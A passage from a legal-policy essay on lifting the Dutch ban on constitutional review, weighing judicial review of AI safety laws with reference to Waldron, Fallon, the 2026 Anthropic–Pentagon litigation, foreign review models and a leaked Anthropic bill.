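The second reading began in the lower house in 2010 and required two-thirds of the votes. The supporters did not have them, so the bill waited through the lower house elections of 2012 and 2017. The government then argued that continuing would be unconstitutional because too much time had passed. The Council of State agreed, and the bill lapsed in 2018. A later change to the constitution made clear that a proposal lapses if the lower house elected after the first reading does not decide on it.

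The government at first wanted to keep the existing balance between parliament and the courts. After the scandal, the lower house asked it in 2021 to propose deleting Article 120. That year the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also suggested that the Netherlands reconsider the ban. Two further Dutch inquiries recommended lifting it in 2024. The country's highest courts also supported a change in their formal opinions to the government.

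### The 2025 draft: which rights and which courts

In July 2025 the government published a draft amendment that would lift the ban in part. Any court could test a statute against a closed list of provisions in the constitution's first chapter. These include equal treatment, the right to vote, freedom of religion, freedom to publish, privacy, protection of the body and the home, a fair trial, free choice of work and freedom of education.

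The government had also considered letting judges decide for themselves which provisions were suitable, as they do with treaties. It explained its choice of a list in DG Openbaar Bestuur & Democratische Rechtsstaat's *Contourennota constitutionele toetsing* (2025), the outline that preceded the draft. A list lets citizens know in advance what they can rely on and protects judges from the accusation that they choose their own powers. But a judge cannot use a provision that is not on the list, even if it plainly gives citizens a right.

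A court that found a conflict would not apply the statute in that case, just as under Article 94. The Dutch government distinguishes two situations. In the first, a man on trial for defamation might successfully invoke freedom of expression, so the judge does not apply the criminal provision to him. The provision itself is sound, and the state can still use it against others. In the second, a statute denies someone a tax advantage because of their sex. This provision is itself defective, and the judge can declare it non-binding. Formally, that ruling also affects only the parties to the case, but in practice other courts will normally follow it if it comes from one of the highest courts, and parliament will have to repair the statute.

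Judges would still hesitate to intervene where they could end a violation only by writing a new rule, as with the tax on savings. The government does not want to change that practice, but says judges may respond differently if the legislature knows about a violation and keeps failing to repair it.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft excludes social rights, such as those concerning employment, housing and the environment. The government reasons that a classic right requires the state to stay out unless it has a good reason to interfere, so a judge can examine that reason. A social right requires the state to make an effort, but the constitution does not specify how much. A judge who decided how much was required would be making a political choice about money.

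Rules about how parliament works and makes statutes also stay beyond review, so a developer still could not complain that the government had skipped the Council of State. A developer also could not argue that clause D gives the minister too much power. Treaties and Kingdom Acts remain exempt. Kingdom Acts are the few statutes made for the whole Kingdom, such as the Passport Act.

The plan's most striking omission is unwritten principles. The government wants judges to test statutes only against standards that the constitution expresses clearly, and it leaves the *Harmonisatiewet* ruling intact. The students who lost that case in 1989 would probably lose again, as would the hospital group that signed a contract just before the cap on training runs, if it relied only on legal certainty.

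Even the parents in the childcare scandal would have had difficulty using the new power. Their debts were disproportionate, but proportionality in itself is not on the list. The constitution's property article deals mainly with expropriation, and its article on social security is one of the excluded social rights. The ban on discrimination could have helped parents whom officials selected by nationality, but courts could already test that practice of the tax administration. The separate plan to amend the General Administrative Law Act would have suited these cases much better, because it would let judges check the proportionality of decisions that a statute dictates.

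In Advocatenorde's *Consultatie voor een voorstel tot wijziging van de Grondwet* (2025), a committee of the Dutch bar association supported the draft but asked the government to let courts test statutes against all fundamental rights and the Charter for the Kingdom, and treaties against the constitution. The government gives practical reasons against testing treaties. Parliament can amend a statute that a court rejects, but it cannot change a treaty without the other countries' agreement, so it should settle any doubts before it approves the treaty.

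### The new clause on limiting rights

Lifting the ban alone would add little protection for several rights, because the constitution mostly regulates who may restrict them, not how far they may be restricted. If a judge tested the legislation on SyRI, the fraud-detection system, against the constitution's privacy article as it stands, the state could answer that parliament had passed a statute, and that would almost settle the case.

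The draft adds a general clause to the first chapter. Any restriction of a fundamental right would have to be proportionate and meet the requirement Dutch lawyers call subsidiarity, which means that the state must choose the least intrusive measure that works. In a case like SyRI, the judge would have to ask whether fraud justified such a far-reaching system and whether the state could have managed with less data. Courts already ask these questions under Article 8 of the European Convention, so in many cases the outcome would be the same.

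The bar committee considered the clause too thin and asked for a more substantial text. For example, the Convention limits the aims that can justify a restriction, whereas the draft requires a reasonable balance without limiting which aims the state may weigh.

The new clause also would not give parliament more power to restrict rights. It sets a further condition for restrictions that the constitution already permits. Where an article permits none, as with the ban on requiring permission to print, proportionality cannot justify one.

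### A separate constitutional court

The 2025 government also wanted to create a constitutional court, and it put this in a second proposal so that either could proceed without the other. A judge who doubted whether a statute, a delegated rule or a decision was constitutional could refer the question to the new court and use its answer to decide the case. Citizens would not be able to go to the court directly.

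Under the outline, a small, odd number of judges would hear each case. Judges would serve a single term of at most nine years. The government had not yet worked out who would appoint them, which is likely to be the most contested question. The government also planned to study whether the court should settle disputes between institutions, for example when a minister refuses to give parliament information.

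A new court would reduce the risk that the Supreme Court and the highest administrative courts disagree about the same statute. That risk was one of the government's reasons for rejecting judicial review before 1983. But a new court could slow cases down. Dutch judges must sometimes refer questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg as well, so a developer who challenged clause A might have to wait for two courts before the judge could rule on the fine. The outline says there will be rules on the order of these questions but does not include them.

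### The Council of State's advice on the draft

In September 2025, the Raad voor de rechtspraak, the council that represents and funds the courts, welcomed the partial lifting of the ban. The government then needed advice from the Council of State, and Mr. Online's *Raad van State ziet afschaffing toetsingsverbod wel zitten* (2026) reported on 8 December that its advisory division was favourable. The division expects judicial review to strengthen citizens' legal protection and make the constitution more prominent in Dutch law. It also advised the government to adjust the list of provisions that judges may test statutes against and the proposed rules on limiting rights, both of which the bar committee had criticized.

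The advice does not change the law. The government has to respond to it and may revise the draft before sending it to parliament. Both chambers then vote by simple majority in the first reading. The second reading has to wait until after the next lower-house election, due in 2030 unless the government falls earlier. Both chambers must then approve the same text with two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 100 of the 150 members in the lower house and 50 of the 75 in the Senate if all members vote.

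The two-thirds requirement defeated Halsema's bill, and the new draft could fail in the same way. The government seems to have limited the list to avoid this. It dropped some provisions from earlier plans, such as those on elections, and kept those with broad support. The political climate is also better than in 2010, since after the scandal several parties promised to introduce judicial review. But 26 senators could block the draft, and politicians angry with judges over asylum rulings may be less willing than in 2021 to give them a new power.

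### Clause A after the amendment

A developer who published model weights without a licence could argue before any Dutch court that clause A violates Article 7. The judge would then have to decide whether weights express "thoughts or feelings" and whether the licence depends on their content, two questions that the ban now keeps open. Higher courts could correct the ruling, and parliament would know what it may regulate.

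If the developer won on both points, the consequences would go beyond those of a ruling under the European Convention. Better drafting could save a licence requirement under the Convention but not under Article 7, because a carefully designed permission is still a permission. The judge would probably declare the licence requirement non-binding instead of making an exception for one developer, and a fine under clause E would then have no legal basis.

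The Dutch Supreme Court has held that courts may not refuse to apply a statute by interpreting a right in the European Convention on Human Rights more generously than the European Court of Human Rights does. The Dutch government presents the proposed constitutional amendment as a way around that limit.

The new power would matter most for universities. EU law probably already overrides clause A for companies' models, but it may still allow the licence requirement for pure research. In that case, the constitution would be a university's best argument. Article 7 would not help against a licence requirement introduced by the EU.

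If weights do not count as thoughts or feelings, the amendment would change little. The developer could invoke another listed right, such as equal treatment, or argue that the licence restricts free choice of work, but both arguments would probably fail against a licence that applies to every large model. The general clause would not help on its own, because a judge applies it only when the state restricts a fundamental right.

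Parliament could reduce the risk under Article 7 by replacing the licence with a duty to notify the minister a month before publication. This duty would be easier to defend than a licence if the minister's only power during that month were to go to a judge. It would be much harder to defend if the minister could forbid the release.

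## Arguments for and against letting courts strike down AI safety laws

The Dutch parliament will vote on lifting the review ban, which has been debated since 1848. According to the Dutch government, two views have shaped the debate. Thorbecke, the ban's first critic, held that the constitution should effectively limit what a statute can do. Donker Curtius, who designed the ban, held that elected lawmakers should decide what the constitution means.

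### The premises of 1848

Donker Curtius could accept Thorbecke's premise that parliament gets its powers from the constitution and still defend the ban on constitutional review. A supreme court decides how far its own powers reach, and parliament could do the same. The premise implies that parliament's powers are limited, but not who should enforce the limits.

Thorbecke also compared the ban to a closed door, because citizens could not invoke those limits. Defenders of the ban can answer that voters may remove lawmakers who ignore the constitution. This works for a law that burdens millions of people, but it does little for the handful of universities that would need a licence under clause A of the example Act, because hardly anyone would change their vote over that requirement. Judges have since gained the power to test statutes against treaties, which gives citizens a partial way around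 the ban.

Donker Curtius relied on the standing of the elected legislature. That premise is stronger now than it was in 1848, when only men who paid enough tax could vote, because the Netherlands gave all adults the vote in 1919. But Thorbecke's supporters can cite the Supreme Court's 1989 remark about the executive's growing influence over legislation.

### Waldron's case against judicial review

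The best-known modern case for Donker Curtius's side is *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron argues against what he calls strong review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute because it violates rights. By that definition, the Netherlands already has strong review under treaties and EU law, and lifting the ban would extend it to the constitution. Waldron does not object to courts reviewing government decisions, because almost everyone accepts that officials need legal authority for what they do.

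He starts from the fact that people who sincerely believe in rights disagree about what those rights require. Two supporters of free speech may disagree about whether it protects racist speech, and a bill of rights is too general to settle the matter. Judges disagree too, and they resolve their disagreements by voting, as legislators do.

A defender of judicial review can answer that people also disagree sincerely about who should have the last word, so disagreement alone does not favour parliament. Waldron therefore needs further reasons, and he offers some about the quality of decisions and others about the fairness of the process.

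Waldron sees no reason to expect courts to protect rights better than a well-functioning legislature. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalized abortion, legalized homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty after serious debate. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935. He also thinks lawsuits distract people from the moral question with arguments about wording and precedent. For example, a court testing clause A against Article 7 of the Dutch constitution would have to ask whether a file of model weights expresses "thoughts or feelings", although most people care more about whether universities should be free to share powerful models.

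A Dutch state commission on the rule of law came to the opposite conclusion in 2024. It found that the constitution plays only a limited part in the work of politicians and senior officials, and expected them to give it more weight if courts could enforce it. Both effects are plausible. Lawmakers may not consider the freedom to publish if they never expect a court to apply Article 7, but if they do expect it, they may consider only what their lawyers think a judge will accept.

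### Fallon's and Dworkin's replies

Richard Fallon, a Harvard law professor, answered the argument about quality in 2008 without claiming that judges are wiser than legislators. He compared judicial review to criminal trials, which make it hard to convict because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. He argued that if failing to protect a right is likewise worse than protecting it too much, a law that restricts rights should have to get past both parliament and the courts.

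Suppose, for example, that ten out of 100 statutes wrongly restrict a right. Courts strike down five of those ten, but also mistakenly strike down eight good statutes. Review then raises the number of errors from ten to thirteen. Fallon's argument still favours review if leaving a right unprotected is more than 1.6 times (eight divided by five) as bad as losing a good statute.

AI safety laws can reverse this calculation. Striking down a statute that would have kept a model from helping someone make a biological weapon could be far worse than delaying a harmless publication. Both sides may also have rights at stake, since the Dutch Supreme Court accepted in *Urgenda* that the state must protect people's lives against known dangers. Fallon's argument is therefore much stronger against a law that restricts speech for a small gain in safety than against one that prevents a catastrophe.

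*In Defense of Judicial Review* argues that someone committed to rights cannot reject judicial review just by showing that it is less democratic. They must also show that better decisions by courts do not make up for the loss of democracy. Hutchinson (2009) criticized both Waldron and Fallon for assuming that there are reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. If there are none, nobody can count the errors in the example above, and courts and legislatures can be compared only on the fairness of their processes.

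Waldron argues that judicial review is unfair because citizens have an equal say in choosing their legislators but no comparable say in choosing judges. A court that overrules parliament replaces the votes of millions with those of a few unelected people. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended judicial review, although Waldron quotes him as admitting that the justices' insight into moral questions is "not spectacularly special". Dworkin thought that democracy requires more than majority voting, because a majority has no right to rule people whom it does not treat as equals. He argued that democracy therefore loses nothing when a court strikes down a law that denies some citizens equal status.

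Waldron replied that something is lost even when the court is right, because citizens did not make the decision themselves. Dworkin's argument also covers only part of AI law. It would apply to a licensing rule that kept critics of the government from publishing a model, since people must be able to take part in political debate as equals. It has little to do with clause B, which limits the size of training runs for everyone.

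### Whether Waldron's conditions hold for AI laws

Waldron's argument applies only to a society that meets four conditions. The society's democratic institutions and its courts must both work reasonably well, most people must take rights seriously, and their disagreements about rights must be in good faith. He accepts that judicial review may be justified where one of these conditions fails.

The Netherlands meets Waldron's conditions about institutions fairly well, with universal suffrage, proportional representation, two chambers and independent courts. The United States is a harder case, and Waldron calls the way it draws electoral districts disgraceful. He also assumes that lawmakers deliberate carefully, so his argument against judicial review would apply less strongly to a licensing law that parliament rushed through in a week after an AI accident than to one that went through consultation,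 committees and two full debates.

The state commission's finding about the constitution casts some doubt on whether Dutch politicians take rights seriously enough. They may be thinking about the European Convention on Human Rights instead, so the finding does not prove that they ignore rights. Still, a legislature that pays little attention to the rights in its own constitution does not quite fit Waldron's description.

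Informed people disagree about whether model weights are a form of expression, so Waldron's condition about disagreement holds for that question. But many disputes about AI laws are about facts, such as whether a model gives real help to an attacker. His case for majority voting is less convincing for these disputes, because a prediction can be wrong even if a majority votes for it.

AI laws also leave many decisions to ministers and agencies, and Waldron's argument does not cover those decisions. Under clause D, for example, the minister could soon replace every number that parliament voted on, and the argument would not cover the new numbers. Waldron also concedes that he has more to explain about old statutes and statutes that courts must interpret extensively.

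### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts reached opposite conclusions in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The dispute concerned decisions by the president and the defence secretary, not a statute, so neither Waldron's argument nor a rule like Article 120 would have kept judges out of it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's demand. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage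 or spy on the military, or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. One of them, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing, lets a company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, as Lawfare explains.

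In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in her reasoning, which *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the D.C. Circuit in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. The judges did not want to manage the military's access to AI during an armed conflict. They called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while the company told the Californian court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

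Lin issued her final ruling in the Northern District of California case *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had violated the procurement statute. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, they partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". One day after completing the designation, the official who had signed the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.

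On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the case under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that act or the constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than to its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

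On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

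### Whether, how strictly and in the meantime

People who argue about judicial review often treat three questions as one: whether a court may review a law or decision at all, how strong a justification it should demand, and whether the measure stays in force until the court rules. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute agreed that they could review the designation but disagreed on the other two questions.

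The government's supporters did not necessarily object to review either. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but argues that she gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier.

The TikTok case shows how courts can review a statute without suspending it. In April 2024, Congress ordered the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that this violated free speech. No court suspended the law, but the Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January and upheld the law a week later, two days before the deadline. The Court gave considerable weight to Congress's judgment that China could use the app to collect data on Americans.

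| Measure | May a court review it? | How strictly? | In force during the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic measures before the Californian court | Yes | Closely, comparing the stated reasons with the evidence | No, after the March injunction |
| Anthropic designation before the D.C. Circuit | Yes | With much deference to the defence secretary | Yes |
| TikTok statute | Yes | Under intermediate scrutiny, with deference on national security | Yes |
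| Dutch statute tested against the constitution | No | Does not arise | Yes |
| Dutch statute tested against a human-rights treaty | Yes | Depends on the right | Usually |

A Dutch statute usually stays in force while a court challenge is pending, because a judge in urgent proceedings may suspend it only if it unmistakably conflicts with a directly binding treaty provision. Parliament could keep that rule if it lifted the ban on constitutional review. The fear that judges will freeze AI safety laws for months is therefore a reason to limit suspensions, but by itself it is not a reason to keep judges from ruling at all.

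### Expertise

The most common objection to judicial review of AI laws is that judges do not understand the technology. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both doubted that the court could second-guess Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

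But judges can often decide a case without predicting what a model will do. In March a Pentagon official warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to the model on the Pentagon's systems, and a week later the official left this danger out of the next statement. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Judge Lin could see that the government's reasons had changed without any training in machine learning.

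That concession also weakens the black-box argument. If a model's opacity were enough reason for courts to defer to the government, the government could exclude any AI company it disliked, since nobody can fully explain how any large model works.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller offered a better version of the objection. Some problems, he wrote, resemble a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. A compute threshold is such a problem, because raising it to help one university also changes which companies need a licence, how many inspectors the state needs and what developers abroad will do. The judge, however, hears only the university and the state. This is a good reason for judges not to choose thresholds themselves, but a weaker reason for them to uphold a threshold that the state cannot explain, because if they reject it, the legislature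 can choose a new one with everyone's interests in view.

### Delay and irreversible harm

Mark and Scher point out that American governments have usually acted after a disaster. Congress created the federal aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it reformed financial regulation only after the 2008 crisis pushed unemployment to 10%. They think waiting may be fatal with a misaligned AI system smarter than people, because there may be no chance to recover.

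Delaying a safety law through judicial review could have the same effect as striking it down. Suppose a judge suspends a ban on publishing model weights for eight months, and a developer publishes dangerous weights in that time. Even if the state later wins the case, it cannot undo the release. If the judge leaves the ban in force and the developer wins, the developer can publish eight months late. Unless the developer goes bankrupt in the meantime, wrongly leaving the ban in force is much easier to repair than wrongly suspending it.

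This is a strong argument against suspending clause A, but it does not require a ban on review. A judge can weigh the two mistakes against each other before deciding whether to suspend the clause, and can hear the case quickly, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok. The argument is weaker for clause B. A developer can delete a model after an unlawful training run, so a suspension does permanent damage only if the model escapes or causes harm before it is deleted.

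Irreversible harm also has to be plausible in each case. The injunction for Anthropic was in force for five months, and Lin found that the government had shown no harm from it. If a state could stop a court from acting just by mentioning a catastrophe, it would have little reason to collect evidence.

Even lawsuits that fail create uncertainty about whether a law will stay in force. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an organization that supports AI transparency laws, warned in Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave these laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Companies may then put off complying, and agencies may hesitate to hire staff to enforce a law that could be struck down. Limiting suspensions would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, because the highest court could still strike down the law.

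### Who goes to court

Another objection is that judicial review mostly serves people who can afford lawyers. xAI could afford to challenge three states' AI laws, which few university research groups could do. Because Americans can rarely sue for stricter laws, lawsuits there mostly push toward less regulation.

Poorer litigants sometimes win, as Bernstein did over his encryption program and civil-rights organizations did over SyRI. But SyRI's opponents challenged state surveillance, which many donors and volunteers care about. A small company that objects to a licence fee will find less support.

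Rich companies can also influence laws outside the courts. A large developer can send lobbyists to the ministry while officials are still drafting a bill, and their discussions can stay private. In court, the other side can answer every argument, and the judge has to explain the ruling in public. Keeping the ban on constitutional review would therefore deny rich companies one way to influence the law but leave them the others.

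### Safety as a pretext

Supporters of judicial review see the Anthropic dispute as a warning of what governments can do in the name of security. Calvert (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* that the August ruling shows the harm officials do when they make flimsy accusations against a company and attack it on social media. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

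The courts blocked the broadest measures. Lin's rulings stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order and lifted the ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors. But the courts did not prevent the Pentagon from excluding Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act, and Lin did not require the government to buy from a company it did not want to work with. A company that depends on government contracts can therefore lose them even if it wins in court.

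Pretext is harder to prove against a statute than against one official's decision. Hegseth's motives were on record in one man's posts and one official's memorandum, whereas the members of a 150-seat lower house may vote for the same bill for different reasons. In 1968 a man who had burned his draft card in protest argued before the American Supreme Court that Congress had banned destroying the cards to silence opponents of the Vietnam War. The Court upheld the ban, holding that lawmakers' alleged motives were not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid statute.

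The danger of pretext is therefore mainly a reason to let courts review individual decisions, which Dutch judges can already do. If a minister used clause A to refuse a licence to a company that had criticized the cabinet, Article 120 would not stop a court from reviewing the refusal. But it would stop courts from testing an Act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, even if the Act named the company and forbade it to publish. The company would then have to rely on treaty protections for property and free expression and against discrimination.

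### Licences that protect established companies

A licence requirement can keep newcomers out of a market, so existing companies sometimes want one. The best-known American cases are about coffins. Louisiana allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them, and when Benedictine monks started selling wooden ones, the state board ordered them to stop. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it did nothing for customers and only protected funeral homes from competition. A different appeals court had upheld a similar Oklahoma rule in 2004, reasoning that a state may favour one of its industries.

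These cases show that courts can stop a licence that only protects a business, but also that they may not want to. Judges who look hard for protectionism can end up striking down useful laws, as they did with the labour statutes that Waldron counted. An AI licence would also be easier to defend than a coffin licence, because the state can point to a danger that the licence might reduce.

Only the largest developers train models with more than 10^26 operations, so Clause A would do little to protect incumbents at first. That would change if the minister lowered the threshold to 10^24. A large company could then spread the cost of tests and lawyers over millions of customers, while a start-up with ten employees might give up. A Dutch court could already review the minister's new threshold, but if parliament put the lower figure in the Act, the start-up would have to rely on European law.

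### People with little voice in parliament

In 1938 the US Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that judges might have to look more closely at laws that harm minorities whom the political process does not protect. In 1980 the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on this idea, arguing that courts should mainly correct failures of democracy, such as laws that those in power use to shut others out. A defender of judicial review could argue that small developers, researchers and individual users need this kind of protection because large companies dominate the debate about AI.

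Waldron distinguishes the people who are outvoted from the people whose rights are at stake, and thinks the danger of tyranny is greatest when they are the same group and the majority does not care about them. Researchers who publish model weights are a small group, but they do not face the kind of prejudice that the 1938 footnote was about. They can write to newspapers, advise ministries and find allies among companies that build on free models. Millions of users can vote, although few will choose a party because of its view on compute thresholds.

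Their problem is mostly that a rule burdens each of them too little, or affects too few of them, for politicians to notice. Courts can help by reviewing individual cases. A university whose project the minister has overlooked can get a judge to consider it, even if no member of parliament asks a question about it.

But people whom an AI accident would harm also have little voice. They cannot organize beforehand because they do not know they will be harmed, and they have no part in a lawsuit between a developer and the state. If clause A came before a court, the state would have to speak for them. A judge who considered only the parties would neglect people with little voice, which is the mistake Ely wanted courts to correct.

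## Limited forms of judicial check

There are options between the Dutch ban and the American power to suspend a statute within weeks. Britain, Canada and Finland each give their judges part of that power, and a legislature can also write judicial checks into an AI statute.

### Britain: a ruling that leaves the statute in force

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British judges must first try to interpret a statute compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. If they cannot, the higher courts may issue a declaration of incompatibility. The declaration does not change the statute or decide the case, and the government may keep enforcing the statute. A minister can then leave the statute as it is or amend it by remedial order, which is quicker than passing a new Act but normally still needs the approval of both houses.

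After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if he could not deport them. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held by eight to one that this was disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. Most of the men who had won were still in custody in March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and also applied to British citizens.

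The UK Parliament or ministers have changed the law after most declarations of incompatibility that survived an appeal, but they are not legally required to. In 2007 a Scottish court declared the ban on voting by convicted prisoners incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament left the ban in place, and ten years later ministers extended the vote only to some prisoners on temporary release.

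The Dutch Supreme Court came close to a declaration in 1989, when it agreed that the Act on tuition fees violated legal certainty but applied it anyway. A formal declaration could require the minister to respond in parliament within three months. It would be safer to amend Article 120 first, since a declaration is hard to reconcile with the rule that a judge "does not enter into" the assessment of a statute's constitutionality. Dutch ministers would also face less pressure than British ones, because a British claimant whom Parliament ignores can go to the European Court of Human Rights, while no international court enforces the Dutch constitution. A developer who won a declaration against clause A would still have to pay the fine.

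### Canada: override clauses and delayed rulings

Canadian courts can strike down statutes that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which has been part of the constitution since 1982. Section 33 lets the federal parliament or a province declare that a statute applies despite some Charter rights, such as free expression, but not others, such as the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Elections must take place at least that often, so voters can judge the legislators before any renewal.

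In December 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a Quebec rule that required commercial signs to be in French only. Within days the province used section 33 to keep the rule for outdoor signs. In 1993, as the override's five-year limit approached, Quebec chose not to renew it and allowed other languages as long as French was clearly predominant.

The weakness of Canada's override is that a legislature can use it before a court has ruled. Quebec's 2019 law barring teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work contained an override from the start. The Supreme Court of Canada had ruled in 1988 that a legislature must use the correct wording but need not give reasons. A Dutch parliament with the same power could add an override to an AI law it passed in the week after an accident. It would be better to allow an override only after a final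 ruling, so that members would know which right they were setting aside.

Canadian courts can also strike down a statute but delay the effect of the ruling. In 1985 the Supreme Court found nearly all of Manitoba's statutes since 1890 invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. It kept them in force while Manitoba translated them, since the province would otherwise have had almost no laws. In 2015 the court gave the federal parliament a year to replace the ban on assisted dying, and it later added four months. The new law came eleven days after the extended deadline.

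When the court delays striking down a law it has found unconstitutional, the people who won the case must still live under that law. In 2020 the court therefore ruled that governments must justify any delay, and that the person who brought the case should normally get an exemption at once.

A delayed ruling would suit clause A because it would prevent a gap in which anyone could publish dangerous weights. The exemption would not suit it, because weights published by a single exempt university would still be available to the whole world.

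### Finland: only evident conflicts

Section 106 of Finland's 2000 constitution requires courts to give the constitution priority if applying a statute would be in "evident conflict" with it. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee does most of the checking before a bill becomes law. Its members are politicians, but they hear from constitutional scholars and by custom put party interests aside. If the committee has considered a question and approved the bill, courts will not normally find an evident conflict on that question.

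In 2012 the Finnish Supreme Court relied on section 106 in refusing to apply a 1981 deadline for paternity suits by people born outside marriage before October 1976. The conflict was hard to deny by then, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Finland over the same deadline two years earlier.

The Finnish rule protects people from clear mistakes, especially those that parliament never discussed, but it does little where the meaning of the constitution is in doubt. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether model weights express "thoughts or feelings", so a Finnish-style judge would probably apply clause A and leave the question almost as open as it is under the Dutch ban.

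### The leaked Anthropic bill

A legislature can also leave a statute beyond challenge but require a judge's approval each time the government uses it. Anthropic had a recent reason to want such a check. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get government approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. Access to both models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of powerful models on unspecified criteria.

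On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

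*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the judge's task. Under the draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought it would make blocking a model harder than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

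Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that mistakes with AI can be irreversible, so the government should be able to block first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the workplace procedure is faster than it sounds, because a judge can stop dangerous work for up to five days without first hearing the employer.

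Calvin's objection to the one-sided weighing is convincing, and adding one sentence would answer it. The refusal of deference is easier to defend, because the government changed its stated reasons within a week in its dispute with Anthropic over the company's supply-chain designation. But refusing deference makes the government's access to evidence more important, and Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator, whom the company chooses, may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

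The word "imminent" may cause more trouble than either. A judge could take it to mean that the attack must be close. Someone who downloads a model's weights today might need a year to build a weapon with the model, but the government can prevent that only before the download. For open publication, the legal test should be whether the release is imminent.

Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers intact. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's rule, reported by The News International, that no other department or official may suspend a model. The June order formally applied to foreign users, but it took the models offline. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts that override state law and says it is open to discussing the rest.

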